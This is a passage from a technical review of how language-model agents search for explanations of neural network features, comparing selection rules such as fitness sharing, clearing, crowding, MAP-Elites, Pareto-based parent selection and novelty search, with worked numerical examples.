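Increasing the number of starting explanations from 5 to 10 raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations from 0.648 to 0.664, but increasing it to 15 raised the correlation only to 0.667. The last increase used 19% more tokens and often added redundant hypotheses, so asking one model for a longer list seems to have produced rewordings rather than new kinds of explanation. The paper gives both four and ten as its standard setting, which makes it hard to tell how many starting explanations its main results used.

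The final explanations are also mostly of one kind. Of the 11 that appear in the paper, nine are about particular words or parts of words, such as "terrestrial", "apartheid" or tokens ending in "m". Many features do respond to single words, and the examples are not a random sample, but the method may also favour such explanations. The proposer's prompt includes an instruction to be specific and gives "English -tion suffixes" as a good example. Testing for a word with a short sentence is also easier than testing for a context. The agent never amplifies a feature, so it cannot test explanations of how a feature affects the model's output.

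### Whether the tests could separate rivals

Keeping several explanations helps little if the tests can't distinguish them. HyVE depends on its tests even more than the other agents do, because it stops at the first hypothesis that passes a test. If a wrong hypothesis passes a weak test, HyVE never looks for a rival explanation.

Khan and colleagues give an example from a circuit that detects spam keywords. One part of the circuit checks each word against a list of keywords, but the agent hypothesized that this part combines information from earlier words to find patterns of spam. To test this, the agent planned to alter the part's activity on spam words, switch off one neuron, and see whether performance dropped. Performance would drop under either account, so the test couldn't distinguish between them.

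The researchers rated each model's plans for 17 parts from 0 (doesn't test the hypothesis) to 2 (tests it fully). GPT-5.4 averaged 1.71, Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.41, Claude Sonnet 4.6 1.24 and Qwen3-Coder 0.71. Although GPT-5.4's plans scored highest, only 52% of its code runs finished without an error, compared with 93% of Claude's.

By contrast, the three stronger models' hypotheses almost always followed from what they had observed, with an average rating of 1.94 out of 2. Khan and colleagues conclude that proposing hypotheses may not be the main bottleneck, and that most failures come later, in testing. This is a reason to doubt that more varied hypotheses would fix a struggling agent. However, the rating measures only whether a hypothesis fits the observations. The word and context accounts of the invented feature both fit a page of sentences containing "so far", so an agent that always proposed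 the word account would get full marks.

Without a fixed procedure, an agent may not test its explanation at all. The researchers gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, running on the same Claude model as HyVE. It intervened in only 15 cases. In another 12 it relied on observation, and in four it guessed the answer from the examples without loading the model. It still identified about 77% of the tasks correctly, as many as HyVE, although it did worse on the individual parts. So a correct final answer is poor evidence that an agent considered and excluded the alternatives.

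The risk of premature convergence was more obvious on a natural circuit, the one Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Three people rated the agents' descriptions of its ten parts. Claude got eight right and two partly right, and GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini got one right and seven wrong, although it had written the best-rated descriptions on the benchmark. It often mistook signals that correlated with the answer for causes of it. The circuit contains parts that look important but have little effect when a researcher intervenes on them, so an agent that stops at the first plausible account will misdescribe them.

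Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, try to make tests of explanations more demanding. They choose sentences that do not activate a feature but closely resemble ones that do, so that an overly broad explanation wrongly predicts activation. They report that these sentences expose biases in existing methods.

For the invented feature, close negatives could change which family leads. Suppose 20 of the 50 inactive passages used "so far" to mean distance. The explanation "fires on the phrase 'so far'" would then be right on only 30 of the 50, and its score would fall from 0.89 to 0.70. The first context wording would stay at 0.80 if it made no new mistakes. The context family would start ahead, so a search with an ordinary top-k history would be more likely to refine it.

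Ma and colleagues also wrote each explanation as separate components and refined explanations in a tree instead of a single line. Both changes improved explanation quality. A tree can help prevent narrowing because it lets a search return to an earlier explanation and revise it in another direction, which Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent failed to do. But if every branch grows from the same first explanation, they may all still end up in one family of explanations.

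### A search whose best answer is known

Researchers seldom know whether a better explanation exists than the language-model explanation they have. They do know for some neurons in image models, where an explanation can be a logical formula over labelled concepts, such as "(cat OR car) AND white". The formula's score is the number of pixels where the neuron fires and the formula is satisfied, divided by the number where at least one of these is true, so a perfect match scores 1.

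The usual way to find such a formula is beam search. The program scores each concept on its own and keeps the best few, often five. It then extends each of these with every other concept, using OR, AND or AND NOT, and again keeps the best few. It repeats this until the formulas reach a fixed length, usually three concepts. This is a top-k history with an exhaustive proposer. The proposer has no prior that favours some extensions over others, so any narrowing comes from selection alone.

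La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, built an algorithm that always finds the best formula of a given length. For each partial formula, it calculates an upper limit on the score any extension could reach, and it discards the partial formula only if this limit is below a score some other formula is certain to reach. Beam search instead discards partial formulas based on their current scores. In the hardest setting, with 1,198 overlapping concepts, the algorithm took about 96 minutes per neuron, roughly as long as ordinary beam search.

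In that setting, beam search returned a different formula from the optimal one for 9% of neurons in ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet. Some of these formulas tied with the optimum and differed only in how they connected the concepts. Excluding ties, beam search returned a worse formula for about 7%, 23% and 28% of neurons, respectively. Most of the differing formulas used different concepts from the optimal one.

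In one example of this loss, beam search explained a neuron with "(table OR sink) AND white", which scored 0.036, while the best formula, "(white AND table) OR sink", scored 0.040. Finding the best formula required keeping "white AND table" among the five best pairs. That pair covers only white tables, so on its own it probably overlapped too little with the neuron's activity to make the list, and beam search can't return to a pair it has dropped. This is the entry barrier described earlier, and here it occurs in a search that uses no language model.

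The losses were frequent but small. Where the two methods disagreed, the optimal formula scored only 5% to 7% higher on average. Many of the neurons were also hard to describe at all. La Rosa and Gilpin treat neurons with scores below 0.04 as uninterpretable, and in DenseNet, which had the most misses, the optimal formulas averaged 0.041 where the methods disagreed. Many formulas score nearly the same for such a neuron, so missing the best one matters little. The losses could be larger in a language-model search, because a weak early candidate has more room to improve as a plain-language explanation than as a formula of three concepts.

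No published study appears to have measured those losses by varying the history an explanation agent sees and counting the resulting families of explanations. *SAGE* comes closest. It tested searches with 5, 10 and 15 starting explanations and recorded accuracy and token use, but not how many families the explanations came from. The controlled comparison outlined earlier, between a top-k history and one stratified by family, has not yet been run.

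## Keeping rival kinds of explanation alive

Niching rules help new families of explanations enter a top-k history by making similar candidates compete with each other, so a candidate unlike the rest can survive with a lower score. Researchers in evolutionary computation developed most of these rules for candidates such as strings of digits and robot designs, but a program can also apply them to a list of scored explanations.

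Early in the search on the invented feature, the history holds nine explanations: six copies of the same word explanation scoring 0.80, two context explanations scoring 0.70 and one output explanation scoring 0.55. Under top-k selection, any new explanation that scores above 0.55 replaces the output explanation.

### Fitness sharing

Fitness sharing divides a candidate's score by the number of similar candidates. Wang, Hu and Bing (2025), in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, used this form of it to search for prompts:

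shared score of i = score of i ÷ Σ over j of s(d_ij), where s(d) = 1 − d/σ if d is below σ, and 0 otherwise

Here d_ij is the distance between candidates i and j, and σ is the sharing radius, beyond which two candidates don't affect each other. The sum includes the candidate itself, which always contributes 1. If explanations in the same family have distance 0 and those in different families are further apart than σ, the sum is the size of the candidate's family.

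| Family | Explanations | Score of each | Shared score of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 6 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Context | 2 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Output | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The search now drops the explanation with the lowest shared score. If it finds a third context explanation, that replaces a word explanation instead of the output explanation, and the shared scores of the five remaining word explanations rise to 0.16 each. If the search keeps finding explanations from all three families, the history settles when the shared scores are about equal. Each family then has slots roughly in proportion to its score, here about four, three and two.

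The rule has a serious flaw. Suppose the proposer also writes "fires on sentences about money", which scores 0.30. This explanation has no neighbours, so it keeps its full score and outranks all six of the word explanations, which the rule has reduced to 0.13, even though their family has the best original score.

The damage depends on how the search uses the shared scores. If it refines explanations in order of shared score, it will work on the money explanation before any word explanation. If it picks parents at random in proportion to shared score, each family's chance of being picked is proportional to its ordinary score, because the division by family size cancels out. The word family gets 34% of the attempts and the money explanation gets 13%. That is tolerable, but ten explanations like it, each from a different family, would together get 59%.

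Part of the problem is that guessing scores 0.50 on balanced accuracy, so an explanation that scores 0.30 should get no credit. If the program subtracts 0.50 before sharing, the word explanations get 0.05 each, the context explanations 0.10 and the output explanation 0.05, while the money explanation falls below zero. The program should still show the proposer the ordinary scores, because a score of 0.13 beside "so far" could lead the proposer to treat the phrase as irrelevant.

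The radius also matters. If distance is the share of test passages on which two explanations disagree, no radius works for the invented feature, because any radius large enough to group the two context wordings also includes a word explanation, as shown earlier. Family labels from a blind judge avoid this problem.

### Clearing and crowding

Clearing keeps the full score of the best explanation in each family and sets the others to zero. The best explanation then scores 0.80 in the word family, 0.70 in the context family and 0.55 in the output family. Unlike fitness sharing, clearing leaves the families in the right order, with the money explanation last among the survivors at 0.30. The other six slots hold explanations that score zero, so a first wording from any new family can enter.

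A variant keeps several explanations per family, as in the stratified history proposed earlier for a controlled comparison, which keeps up to five from each. This uses more slots but lets the proposer compare several wordings, which is useful if small changes in wording change the score a lot.

Deterministic crowding needs no measure of similarity. Each new explanation competes only with the one it revises, and replaces that one if it scores at least as well. If revising a context explanation raises its score from 0.70 to 0.75, the revision is kept, even though it still scores below every word explanation. Crowding wouldn't remove the five spare copies among the word explanations, but they could no longer take slots from other families.

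Crowding assumes that revisions stay close to their parents, but a language model can switch to a different family of explanation in one revision. Suppose the proposer revises a context explanation that scored 0.70 and returns "fires on the phrase 'so far'", which scores higher. The revision replaces its parent, and the context family loses a slot. The InterpAgent run that moved from troubleshooting to informal French in its first revision made a jump of this size. To prevent such losses, the program can check whether each revision has changed family. If it has, the revision should compete with the most similar explanation in the history instead of with its parent.

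The starting explanations also matter more under crowding. With the prior assumed earlier, eight independent starts include at least one context explanation 83% of the time, but all three families only 68%.

### Islands and archives

An island model splits a search into several smaller ones, each with its own history, and occasionally copies a good candidate from one to another. FunSearch used this kind of search with a language model that rewrites programs to solve mathematical problems, according to *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (2026). *The Little Scientist* (2026) notes that island models also inspired the program database of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's later system for improving code.

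Suppose one island has five slots, all filled with context explanations scoring around 0.80, and a word explanation scoring 0.89 arrives from another island. If the first island uses top-k selection and its proposer copies slots evenly, then by the takeover formula the word family fills all five slots after about ten proposals. The search may not find the context family's 0.95 wording in that time. The same migration does no harm later, once the context explanations have improved.

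*Investigating the effects Diversity Mechanisms have on Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic Environments* (2016) found that variety fell and scores rose at every migration in an experiment with island models. Too little exchange is also a problem. *PACEvolve*, a framework for long searches with language models, lists the failure to make use of parallel searches as one of three common weaknesses. A cautious approach is to run the islands separately until their scores level off and only then exchange explanations.

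MAP-Elites replaces the ranked list with a grid, called an archive, and keeps the best candidate in each cell. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) describes one round of it in four steps, which look like this for explanations:

1. The program picks a random explanation from the archive.
2. The proposer revises it.
3. The scorer rates the new explanation, and the descriptor assigns it to a cell.
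4. The new explanation enters if its cell is empty or if it beats the current occupant.

With one cell per family, only three of the nine explanations remain, at 0.80, 0.70 and 0.55. A family with an empty cell faces no entry barrier, so the first context explanation always gets in. The chance of never admitting one in 50 proposals therefore falls from the 76% calculated earlier to 0.5%.

However, random picking gives weak families as many tests as strong ones. With three cells, the output family gets a third of the tests even though its detection score can't rise much above 0.60. With 20 cells and 50 tests, each family gets only two or three, far fewer than the expert's method needed to win in the graphics-code runs.

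| Rule | What a new explanation has to beat | Needs a similarity measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k history | The lowest score in the history | No | New families rarely enter |
| Fitness sharing | The lowest shared score | Yes | Lone bad explanations rank too high |
| Clearing | The lowest score after clearing | Yes | May discard useful wordings |
| Deterministic crowding | Its own parent | No | A revision can switch families |
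| Islands | The lowest score on its island | No | Migrants can take over |
| MAP-Elites | The best explanation in its cell | Yes | Weak cells use up tests |

Clearing is probably the easiest method to adopt for a search with a few families and 50 to 200 tests. The history remains a ranked list, and the only addition is a family label for each explanation.

### What the theory of TwoMax shows

Mathematicians have compared several of these rules on TwoMax, the test problem in which the all-zeros and all-ones strings are equally good. Friedrich, Oliveto and colleagues proved in *Theoretical analysis of diversity mechanisms for global exploration* that the basic algorithm needs a mechanism for maintaining variety if it is to find both strings, but that some of these mechanisms fail. The table combines their results, as Sudholt restates them, with later ones. The strings have n digits and the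 population has μ members.

| Rule | Conditions | Does the search find both peaks? |
|---|---|---|
| None | μ far below n/log n | Almost never, even in n^(n−1) steps |
| No exact duplicates | μ far below √n | Almost never, even in n^(n−2) steps |
| One candidate per score | μ at most polynomial in n | Almost never, even in exponentially many steps |
| Deterministic crowding | μ at most polynomial in n | With probability at least 1 − 2^(1−μ) |
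| Fitness sharing, choosing the best whole population | μ at least 2, radius n/2 | Yes |
| Fitness sharing, original form | μ at least 3 | Yes |
| Clearing | Radius n/2 | Yes |

"Almost never" means that the probability approaches zero as the strings get longer. The successful rules need on the order of μ × n × log n steps on average. The original form of fitness sharing scores each candidate separately instead of comparing whole populations. With a population of two, its chance of finding both peaks in a reasonable time is below one half, according to a review of earlier results in *Runtime Analysis of Probabilistic Crowding and Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation* (2018).

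Under crowding, each member starts its own line of descent, which never interacts with the others and is equally likely to end at either peak. The search misses a peak only if the other μ − 1 lines all end where the first one does, which has probability (1/2)^(μ−1). A population of two therefore finds both peaks half the time, and a population of eight finds them 99.2% of the time.

Allowing only one candidate per score also fails. Once the population has reached the all-zeros string, changing almost any digit produces a slightly worse string. These strings replace ones with equal scores on the other side, which can only improve through much rarer changes. An explanation search with this rule would have the same problem. After refining "so far" to 0.90, the proposer can easily write worse word explanations at 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, and each would replace a context explanation with the same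 score. The remaining explanations would have different scores but could all belong to the word family.

TwoMax is easier than a search for explanations in several ways. Its scores contain no noise, its peaks are equally easy to reach, and the right radius follows from the design of the problem. If only 20% of starting explanations are about the context, crowding needs 14 starting explanations for a 95% chance that at least one is about the context. On TwoMax, six members find both peaks 97% of the time. Covantes Osuna and Sudholt note in *Empirical Analysis of Diversity-preserving Mechanisms on Example Landscapes for Multimodal Optimisation* that it isn't clear which mechanism is best in general, so they tested nine of them on more complicated problems.

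Probabilistic crowding barely favours the better candidate when scores are close. Each candidate wins with a probability proportional to its score, so an explanation scoring 0.90 would beat one scoring 0.89 only 50.3% of the time. *Runtime Analysis of Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation* (2022) reports that probabilistic crowding can match deterministic crowding on TwoMax if the scores are first rescaled to exaggerate such differences.

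The proofs count steps but set no limit on them, whereas an explanation search has a budget. In the 2016 experiment on TwoMax, only clearing, crowding and fitness sharing kept candidates near both peaks, but none of the three reached the top of either peak during the run, while the basic algorithm reached the top of one. Protecting several families can therefore leave all of them unfinished, which is a good reason to protect only a few when the budget allows few tests.

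### Keeping whatever is best at something

A more recent rule protects candidates according to the examples that they handle best. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, developed it for optimizing prompts. Their system runs a prompt on a few examples, shows a language model what went wrong, and asks for a revised prompt. A revision that beats its parent on those few examples goes on to a larger validation set and joins the pool. The system then chooses the next parent as follows:

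1. For each validation example, find the best score that any prompt in the pool has achieved.
2. Keep every prompt that achieves the best score on at least one example.
3. Remove a prompt if another does at least as well on every example and better on at least one.
4. Pick a parent at random, weighted by the number of examples on which it is best.

The prompts that survive the third step form a Pareto front, meaning that none of them is worse than another on every example. A prompt with a poor average can stay in the search if it solves an example that the others fail.

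Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule against two alternatives, changing only how the system chose parents. One alternative always revised the prompt with the best average score, and the other was a beam search that kept the four best prompts. They ran the tests with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on four tasks: answering questions that require several documents (HotpotQA), following precise instructions (IFBench), checking claims (HoVer) and protecting private information (PUPA).

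| Parent selection | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 42.33 | 36.90 | 35.33 | 80.82 | 48.84 |
| Best average | 58.33 | 30.44 | 45.33 | 85.45 | 54.89 |
| Beam search | 57.33 | 36.39 | 41.00 | 81.08 | 53.95 |
| Best on some example | 62.33 | 38.61 | 52.33 | 91.85 | 61.28 |

The new rule gained 12.44 points over the original prompt, about twice as much as always revising the best prompt (6.05) or using beam search (5.11). It also came first on every task. One search that always revised the best prompt found an improvement in its first step and then used up its budget trying to refine it.

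Keeping four prompts instead of one didn't help, probably because the four best prompts were similar, but Agrawal and colleagues didn't count families of prompts to confirm this. The experiment covers one small model and reports no error ranges. It is still the best available evidence that a selection rule can improve a language-model search, because only the selection rule changed. It doesn't directly test a top-k history, since the proposer saw one parent at a time instead of a ranked list.

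Agrawal, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the rule to code and other kinds of text in *optimize_anything*. On a problem of packing 26 circles into a square, the front kept programs from several families of algorithm, including greedy methods and linear programming. The researchers credit this variety with preventing premature convergence. Their system reached a sum of radii of 2.63598 in 63 evaluations, while OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, reached 2.6307 in 200 evaluations with the same proposer.

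That comparison doesn't isolate the front's contribution, because the proposer in *optimize_anything* also received detailed feedback about each failure. Without that feedback, the system reached only 94% of the best score. In *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026), a much simpler system that kept no rival programs set ten records on related packing problems for 28 dollars. Claude Fable 5.1 worked from only the best program, a scoreboard and a list of ideas it had already tried. A strong proposer with a record of its past ideas may not always need a protected population.

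### Groups of passages instead of single examples

An explanation search can use the same rule with groups of passages in place of examples. Of the 50 active passages for the invented feature, 40 contain "so far" and ten don't. The program scores each explanation separately on the two groups and keeps any that scores highest on either group.

Each group needs inactive passages as well as active ones, because an explanation such as "fires on everything" would otherwise get every passage right and rank first in both groups. The table gives the balanced accuracy when each group includes the same 50 inactive passages, assuming that the first context wording covers 36 of the 40 passages with the phrase and 9 of the 10 without it.

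| Explanation | All passages | With "so far" | Without "so far" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on "so far", except before "away" | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Fires on the phrase "so far" | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Fires where a text talks about progress | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Fires on everything | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The refined word explanation scores highest on the first group and the context explanation scores highest on the second, so each becomes the parent half the time. The rule removes the other word explanation because the refined one scores higher on both groups. It therefore discards redundant rewordings and keeps the context explanation, without labels showing which family each explanation belongs to.

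The choice of groups now determines which explanations the search keeps. If the ten passages without "so far" were spread evenly over five mixed groups, the refined word explanation would score 0.90 in each group, and the context explanation would score about 0.80 and lead none. One option is to cluster the active passages by their embeddings before the search starts. Another is to group them by their most strongly activating token, which would separate the two groups here. The groups also need to be large enough, because with ten active passages in a group, a single passage moves the score by 0.05, and an explanation can easily take the lead by luck.

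This approach is especially useful for a polysemantic feature, one that fires on several unrelated kinds of input. Suppose a neuron fires on words about cats in 70% of its active passages and on court rulings in the other 30%. A perfect description of the cat passages scores 0.85 overall, and a perfect description of the court rulings scores 0.65. A top-k history soon fills with versions of the cat explanation. Scoring the two groups of passages separately keeps both explanations in the history, and the proposer can then combine them into one that covers the whole neuron and could score 1.00.

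Combining good candidates doesn't always help, so the program should test the combined explanation like any other. When Agrawal and colleagues let GEPA merge prompts from different lines of descent, the average score over six tasks rose from 65.22 to 66.36 with GPT-4.1 Mini but fell from 54.85 to 52.40 with Qwen3 8B. They suspect that the merges came too early for the smaller model, before the lines had become different enough.

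The groups could also be different tests. If the program scores each explanation on detection, fuzzing and an intervention, it can keep the output explanation of the invented feature because that explanation scores highest on the intervention, even though its detection score is 0.60. *optimize_anything* supports this kind of selection for problems with several partial scores.

After the program chooses a parent, the passages it shows the proposer also affect the revision. *AdaGEPA* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2026) kept GEPA's rule for choosing parents and changed only the examples the proposer saw. When all the examples targeted past failures and neglected kinds of task, early prompts improved, but the advantage didn't consistently last. Replacing at most one example in three with a targeted one improved average results on six benchmarks. By analogy, a proposer revising the "so far" explanation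 might see one passage that sums up progress without that phrase, alongside its usual passages.

### Tests of niching with language models

Wang and colleagues are among the few to have tested fitness sharing in a search involving a language model, and fitness sharing did poorly. They improved prompts by deleting words from them, which often left nonsense that worked better than the original. Their search converged prematurely, especially with weak models, so they compared several remedies by having GPT-2 rate reviews from one to five stars, and averaged the results over three prompts.

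Fitness sharing made slow progress. Most of the other remedies, such as choosing parents at random or enlarging the population when progress stalled, also made little progress between 4,000 and 10,000 tested prompts. Two remedies worked better. One replaced the whole population with randomly changed offspring after five generations without progress. The other, regularized evolution, let only new offspring compete for places in the population, so even a very good prompt couldn't stay indefinitely.

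Wang and colleagues suspect that sharing was sensitive to the scale of the scores, as in the example with the money explanation. The radius may be another reason. They set it to 2, counted in differing words or word pieces, so two prompts shared their scores only if they differed in at most one place. A single mutation could delete up to four words or word pieces, so a prompt could escape the penalty with a trivial change. The proofs for TwoMax instead use a radius of half the string. In explanation search, a radius as small as 2 would be like treating every rewording of "so far" as a new family.

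The trial is therefore weak evidence against sharing scores by family. It also used random deletions instead of a language model's proposals, so it provides little evidence about a proposer with a strong prior. The two other approaches succeeded, which suggests that removing old candidates can help, as in Hornby's age-based competition. An explanation search can do this safely if it stores its best explanation outside the history.

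*Partition to Evolve* (Hu and Zhang, 2025) reports a more favourable result. Its method divides the algorithms written by a language model into niches according to their features, then searches the niches partly separately and partly together. The method outperformed FunSearch and EoH, another evolutionary system, and on resource-scheduling tasks its algorithms improved on widely used ones by up to 90.1%. But that figure compares finished algorithms, not searches with and without niches, and the method also prompted the model differently. FunSearch already uses islands, so beating it doesn't show that niches are better than no protection.

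*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* was the main early test of an archive with language models. Its system used a language model to write short texts, rate their quality and assign them to cells, for example by whether a story was closer to romance or horror. One comparison method resembled a top-k history, since it kept the 100 best texts and used them as examples for new ones. Each method ran for 2,000 rounds, five times per task.

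The archive did significantly better on the sum of the best quality scores in each cell, but this measure favours archives by design because an empty cell adds nothing. Human ratings of individual texts were less clear. The archive's texts averaged 3.90, compared with 3.53 for the search that kept the 100 best and 4.13 for texts written from a fixed prompt without a search. The archive improved on keeping the 100 best in both variety and quality, but the researchers had not shown that searching produced better individual texts than the fixed prompt.

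They also used GPT-4 to write poems for a grid of five genres and five tones, with 200 attempts per method. The best ratings in each cell added up to 130 for the archive (95% interval 118 to 145), 99 for repeatedly rewriting the same first poem, and 76 for writing unrelated poems. The archive still left some cells empty, including some for limericks. Telling the model which genre and tone to aim for each time filled the gaps, but asking for a new poem of a random genre and tone then worked about as well as rewriting poems from the archive.

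That last result suggests a first step for explanation search that needs little compute. If someone can name the likely families of explanation in advance, the program can prompt directly for a word explanation, a context explanation and an output explanation before refining any of them. An archive is then mainly useful for keeping these starting points while the search improves them.

### What an archive cannot protect

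An archive reliably keeps rival families of explanation only if its descriptor separates them. With the rough descriptor used for the invented feature, the perfect-tense explanation shares a cell with the context explanations, and the archive drops whichever scores lower at first. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* describes a similar limitation for stories. A grid based on genre won't lead the search to try both first-person and third-person narration unless someone adds point of view as another dimension. When the researchers sorted stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories neglected the relationship between the two.

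Adding more cells is only a partial solution. If "so far" and "to date" each have a cell, the archive only looks more varied, and the extra cells take tests away from families that need refinement. A practical compromise is to keep a few broad families and add an "other" cell that holds several explanations, so unexpected ideas don't immediately compete for one place.

These rules also cannot protect a family that the search has never reached. In the graphics-code runs that GPT-5.4 and Qwen started with a method other than the expert's, an archive's cell for the expert's method would have stayed empty until the budget ran out. Such a search needs a way to change what the proposer writes.

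## Searching for novelty and adding variation

Researchers have also tried to change which candidates a search produces. Novelty search rewards a candidate for being unlike earlier ones and ignores its score. Simpler remedies keep the score and add variation, for example through more random proposals or a second language model. In tests, some of these remedies produced more varied proposals, but most of the searches still narrowed.

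### Novelty search and deception

A search problem is deceptive when following the score leads away from the best answer. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare this to a finger trap, which people escape by pushing their fingers together instead of pulling them apart. Explaining the invented feature is a mildly deceptive problem, because a search that has refined the "so far" explanation to 0.90 has to work on a context explanation that scores 0.80 before it can reach 0.95.

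Lehman and Stanley replace the score with a measure of novelty, the average distance from a candidate to its k nearest neighbours:

novelty of x = (1/k) × Σ over the k nearest neighbours of dist(x, neighbour)

The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of earlier candidates. Unlike the archives in the previous section, this one keeps every new candidate whose novelty is above a threshold, whether or not the candidate is good. Later candidates that resemble those in the archive therefore get low novelty scores.

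They tested the method on a simulated robot in a maze, using an evolutionary algorithm to develop the small neural networks that steered it. One version of the search rewarded networks when the robot finished close to the goal. Another rewarded them when the robot finished far from where earlier robots had finished, and a third selected networks at random. All other settings were the same. In the harder of two mazes, dead ends lead close to the goal, and the real route first leads away from it. Each run could test up to 250,000 networks.

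| Selection | Medium maze solved | Average tests needed | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| By novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| By closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| At random | 21 of 40 | – | 4 of 40 |

In the hard maze, following the score worked no better than selecting at random. Novelty search succeeded because robots stop earning a reward for reaching a dead end once several have finished there, so the search moves on to other corridors. Fitness sharing among networks with similar structures didn't prevent the score-based search from failing. Two-legged robots trained with novelty search also walked farther, travelling 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres when distance was the reward.

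### Why most new explanations are bad ones

Novelty search depends on limits to what a candidate can do. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, robots could wander into the empty space outside, where every new spot counted as novel. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and a search that followed the score solved it in 2.

Searching for explanations is like searching the open maze, because a proposer can write any number of false statements about a feature. Lehman and Stanley warn that classification tasks may lack the natural limits that novelty search needs. Their warning is relevant here because detection scoring treats an explanation as a classifier.

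A short calculation shows how serious this is. Suppose the search uses the distance described earlier, the share of test passages on which two predictions differ. Whenever two yes-or-no predictions differ, one of them is wrong, so:

distance between two explanations ≤ error rate of the first + error rate of the second

The best word explanation of the invented feature is wrong on 10 of the 100 passages and the best context explanation is wrong on 5. They can therefore differ on at most 15 passages, and they do differ on 15. "Fires on sentences about money" scores 0.30, so it is wrong on 70 passages and must differ from the word explanation on at least 60. Novelty search would give the money explanation at least four times as much credit as the best context explanation.

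Once the archive contains an accurate explanation, any explanation far from it must be inaccurate. Lehman and Stanley suggest a minimum criterion for tasks without natural limits, so that novelty would count only for candidates that pass a basic test. With a minimum score of 0.70, the first context wording would qualify at 0.80 and the money explanation would not. The output explanation, at 0.60, would also fail, so it needs a separate criterion based on an intervention.

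Novelty search also doesn't select for improvements to an answer it has already found. In the maze this didn't matter, because the program stopped when a robot came within five units of the goal. An explanation search has no such stopping point, since nobody knows the highest attainable score. Lehman and Stanley suggest using the score to refine the most promising results of a novelty search. In a replication they cite, novelty alone solved the maze fastest, but combining it with the score gave more exact solutions. Zhang and colleagues found that novelty helped mainly when a search was already concentrated, which also supports using it occasionally, after the history has narrowed.

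### What counts as different

Which candidates count as new depends on the distance measure. In one experiment, Lehman and Stanley divided the hard maze into squares and treated robots that finished in the same square as identical. Novelty search still solved the maze when the grid had only four squares. It needed the most tests with 16 squares, averaging 117,107, about three times the usual number. But when they recorded only how far each robot finished from the goal, novelty search solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs. Robots in different corridors can be equally far from the goal, so this measure failed to distinguish the positions that led to a solution.

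This suggests that a few broad families of explanations may be enough, but that the score is a poor measure of how much explanations differ, because a word explanation and a context explanation that both score 0.80 would look identical.

Measuring the distance between texts can also go wrong. Here are three explanations of the invented feature:

- **A:** "Fires on the phrase 'so far'"
- **B:** "Detects the adverb 'far' when the intensifier 'so' comes directly before it"
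- **C:** "Makes a date likelier after the phrase 'so far'"

A simple text distance between two explanations is the share of their words that appear in only one of them. It is 0.79 between A and B and 0.64 between A and C, so B counts as more novel than C. But B picks out exactly the same passages as A, while C belongs to the output family. Embedding distances can be wrong in similar ways, as discussed earlier.

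Comparing predicted activations solves the first problem, because A and B have a distance of zero. But it may create another, because a scorer predicting where the feature fires could apply C by looking for "so far". C would then also have a distance of zero, even though only an intervention can test what it adds.

A language model can also assign the family labels. In the creative-writing tests of *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, the model and a human agreed on the category of 83% of the archive's texts, and two humans agreed on 80%. For texts from the search that kept only the 100 best, the model and a human agreed on 63%, and two humans agreed on 73%. The samples are small, but they suggest that a judge's labels are worth extra checking when the search has narrowed.

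### Rejecting near-duplicates

Filtering out repeats before testing them takes less compute than any other use of a distance measure. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes a system for improving programs that does this. The system computes an embedding of each new program and compares it with the embeddings of programs in the same subpopulation. If the highest similarity is above 0.95, a language model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different, and the system rejects the program if it isn't.

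In an experiment on packing 26 circles into a square, Lange and colleagues found that the embedding filter improved results substantially, while the additional judge helped only slightly. But the filter doesn't guarantee new ideas. When they started the full system from existing solutions to ten programming contests, it raised scores by about 2.3% on average, but its changes stayed close to the original algorithms.

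A text filter saves money because scoring an explanation costs much more than writing one. If half of all proposals are near-duplicates, filtering them out lets a budget of 50 tests cover about 100 proposals instead of 50. If the context family enters the history once in 180 proposals, its chance of entering at all rises from 24% to 43%. That is a useful gain for little effort, but the family will probably still be missing.

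A filter that rejects every close paraphrase can also do harm, because small changes in wording sometimes move a detection score by 20 points or more, and a new family of explanations needs that refinement. One option is to test a suspected duplicate on ten of the 100 passages first and drop it if its predictions match those of the explanation it resembles. If the ten are chosen at random, the best word explanation and the best context explanation would look identical about 18% of the time. Using passages written to separate the two would make this mistake much rarer.

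### Four ways to add variation

Ran and colleagues tested several common remedies on their molecule task. They raised the temperature to 1.3, had about one proposal in ten ignore earlier molecules, let the model search the literature and databases on the web, or used two language models as proposers. They also counted the MCCE runs described earlier among the remedies. All the remedies were in place from the start, so the experiment tested only whether they prevent narrowing, not whether they help a search that is already stuck.

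The table adds up the published results for each model. The first row shows the same search without a remedy.

| Remedy | Runs | Strong support | Limited support | New proposals | Effective scaffolds at the end | Average best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 16 | 3 | 27% | 1.9 | 4.03 |
| Higher temperature | 15 | 8 | 3 | 40% | 1.8 | 4.09 |
| Some proposals without parents | 20 | 14 | 3 | 26% | 2.4 | 4.05 |
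| Web search | 20 | 9 | 4 | 30% | 4.7 | 4.11 |
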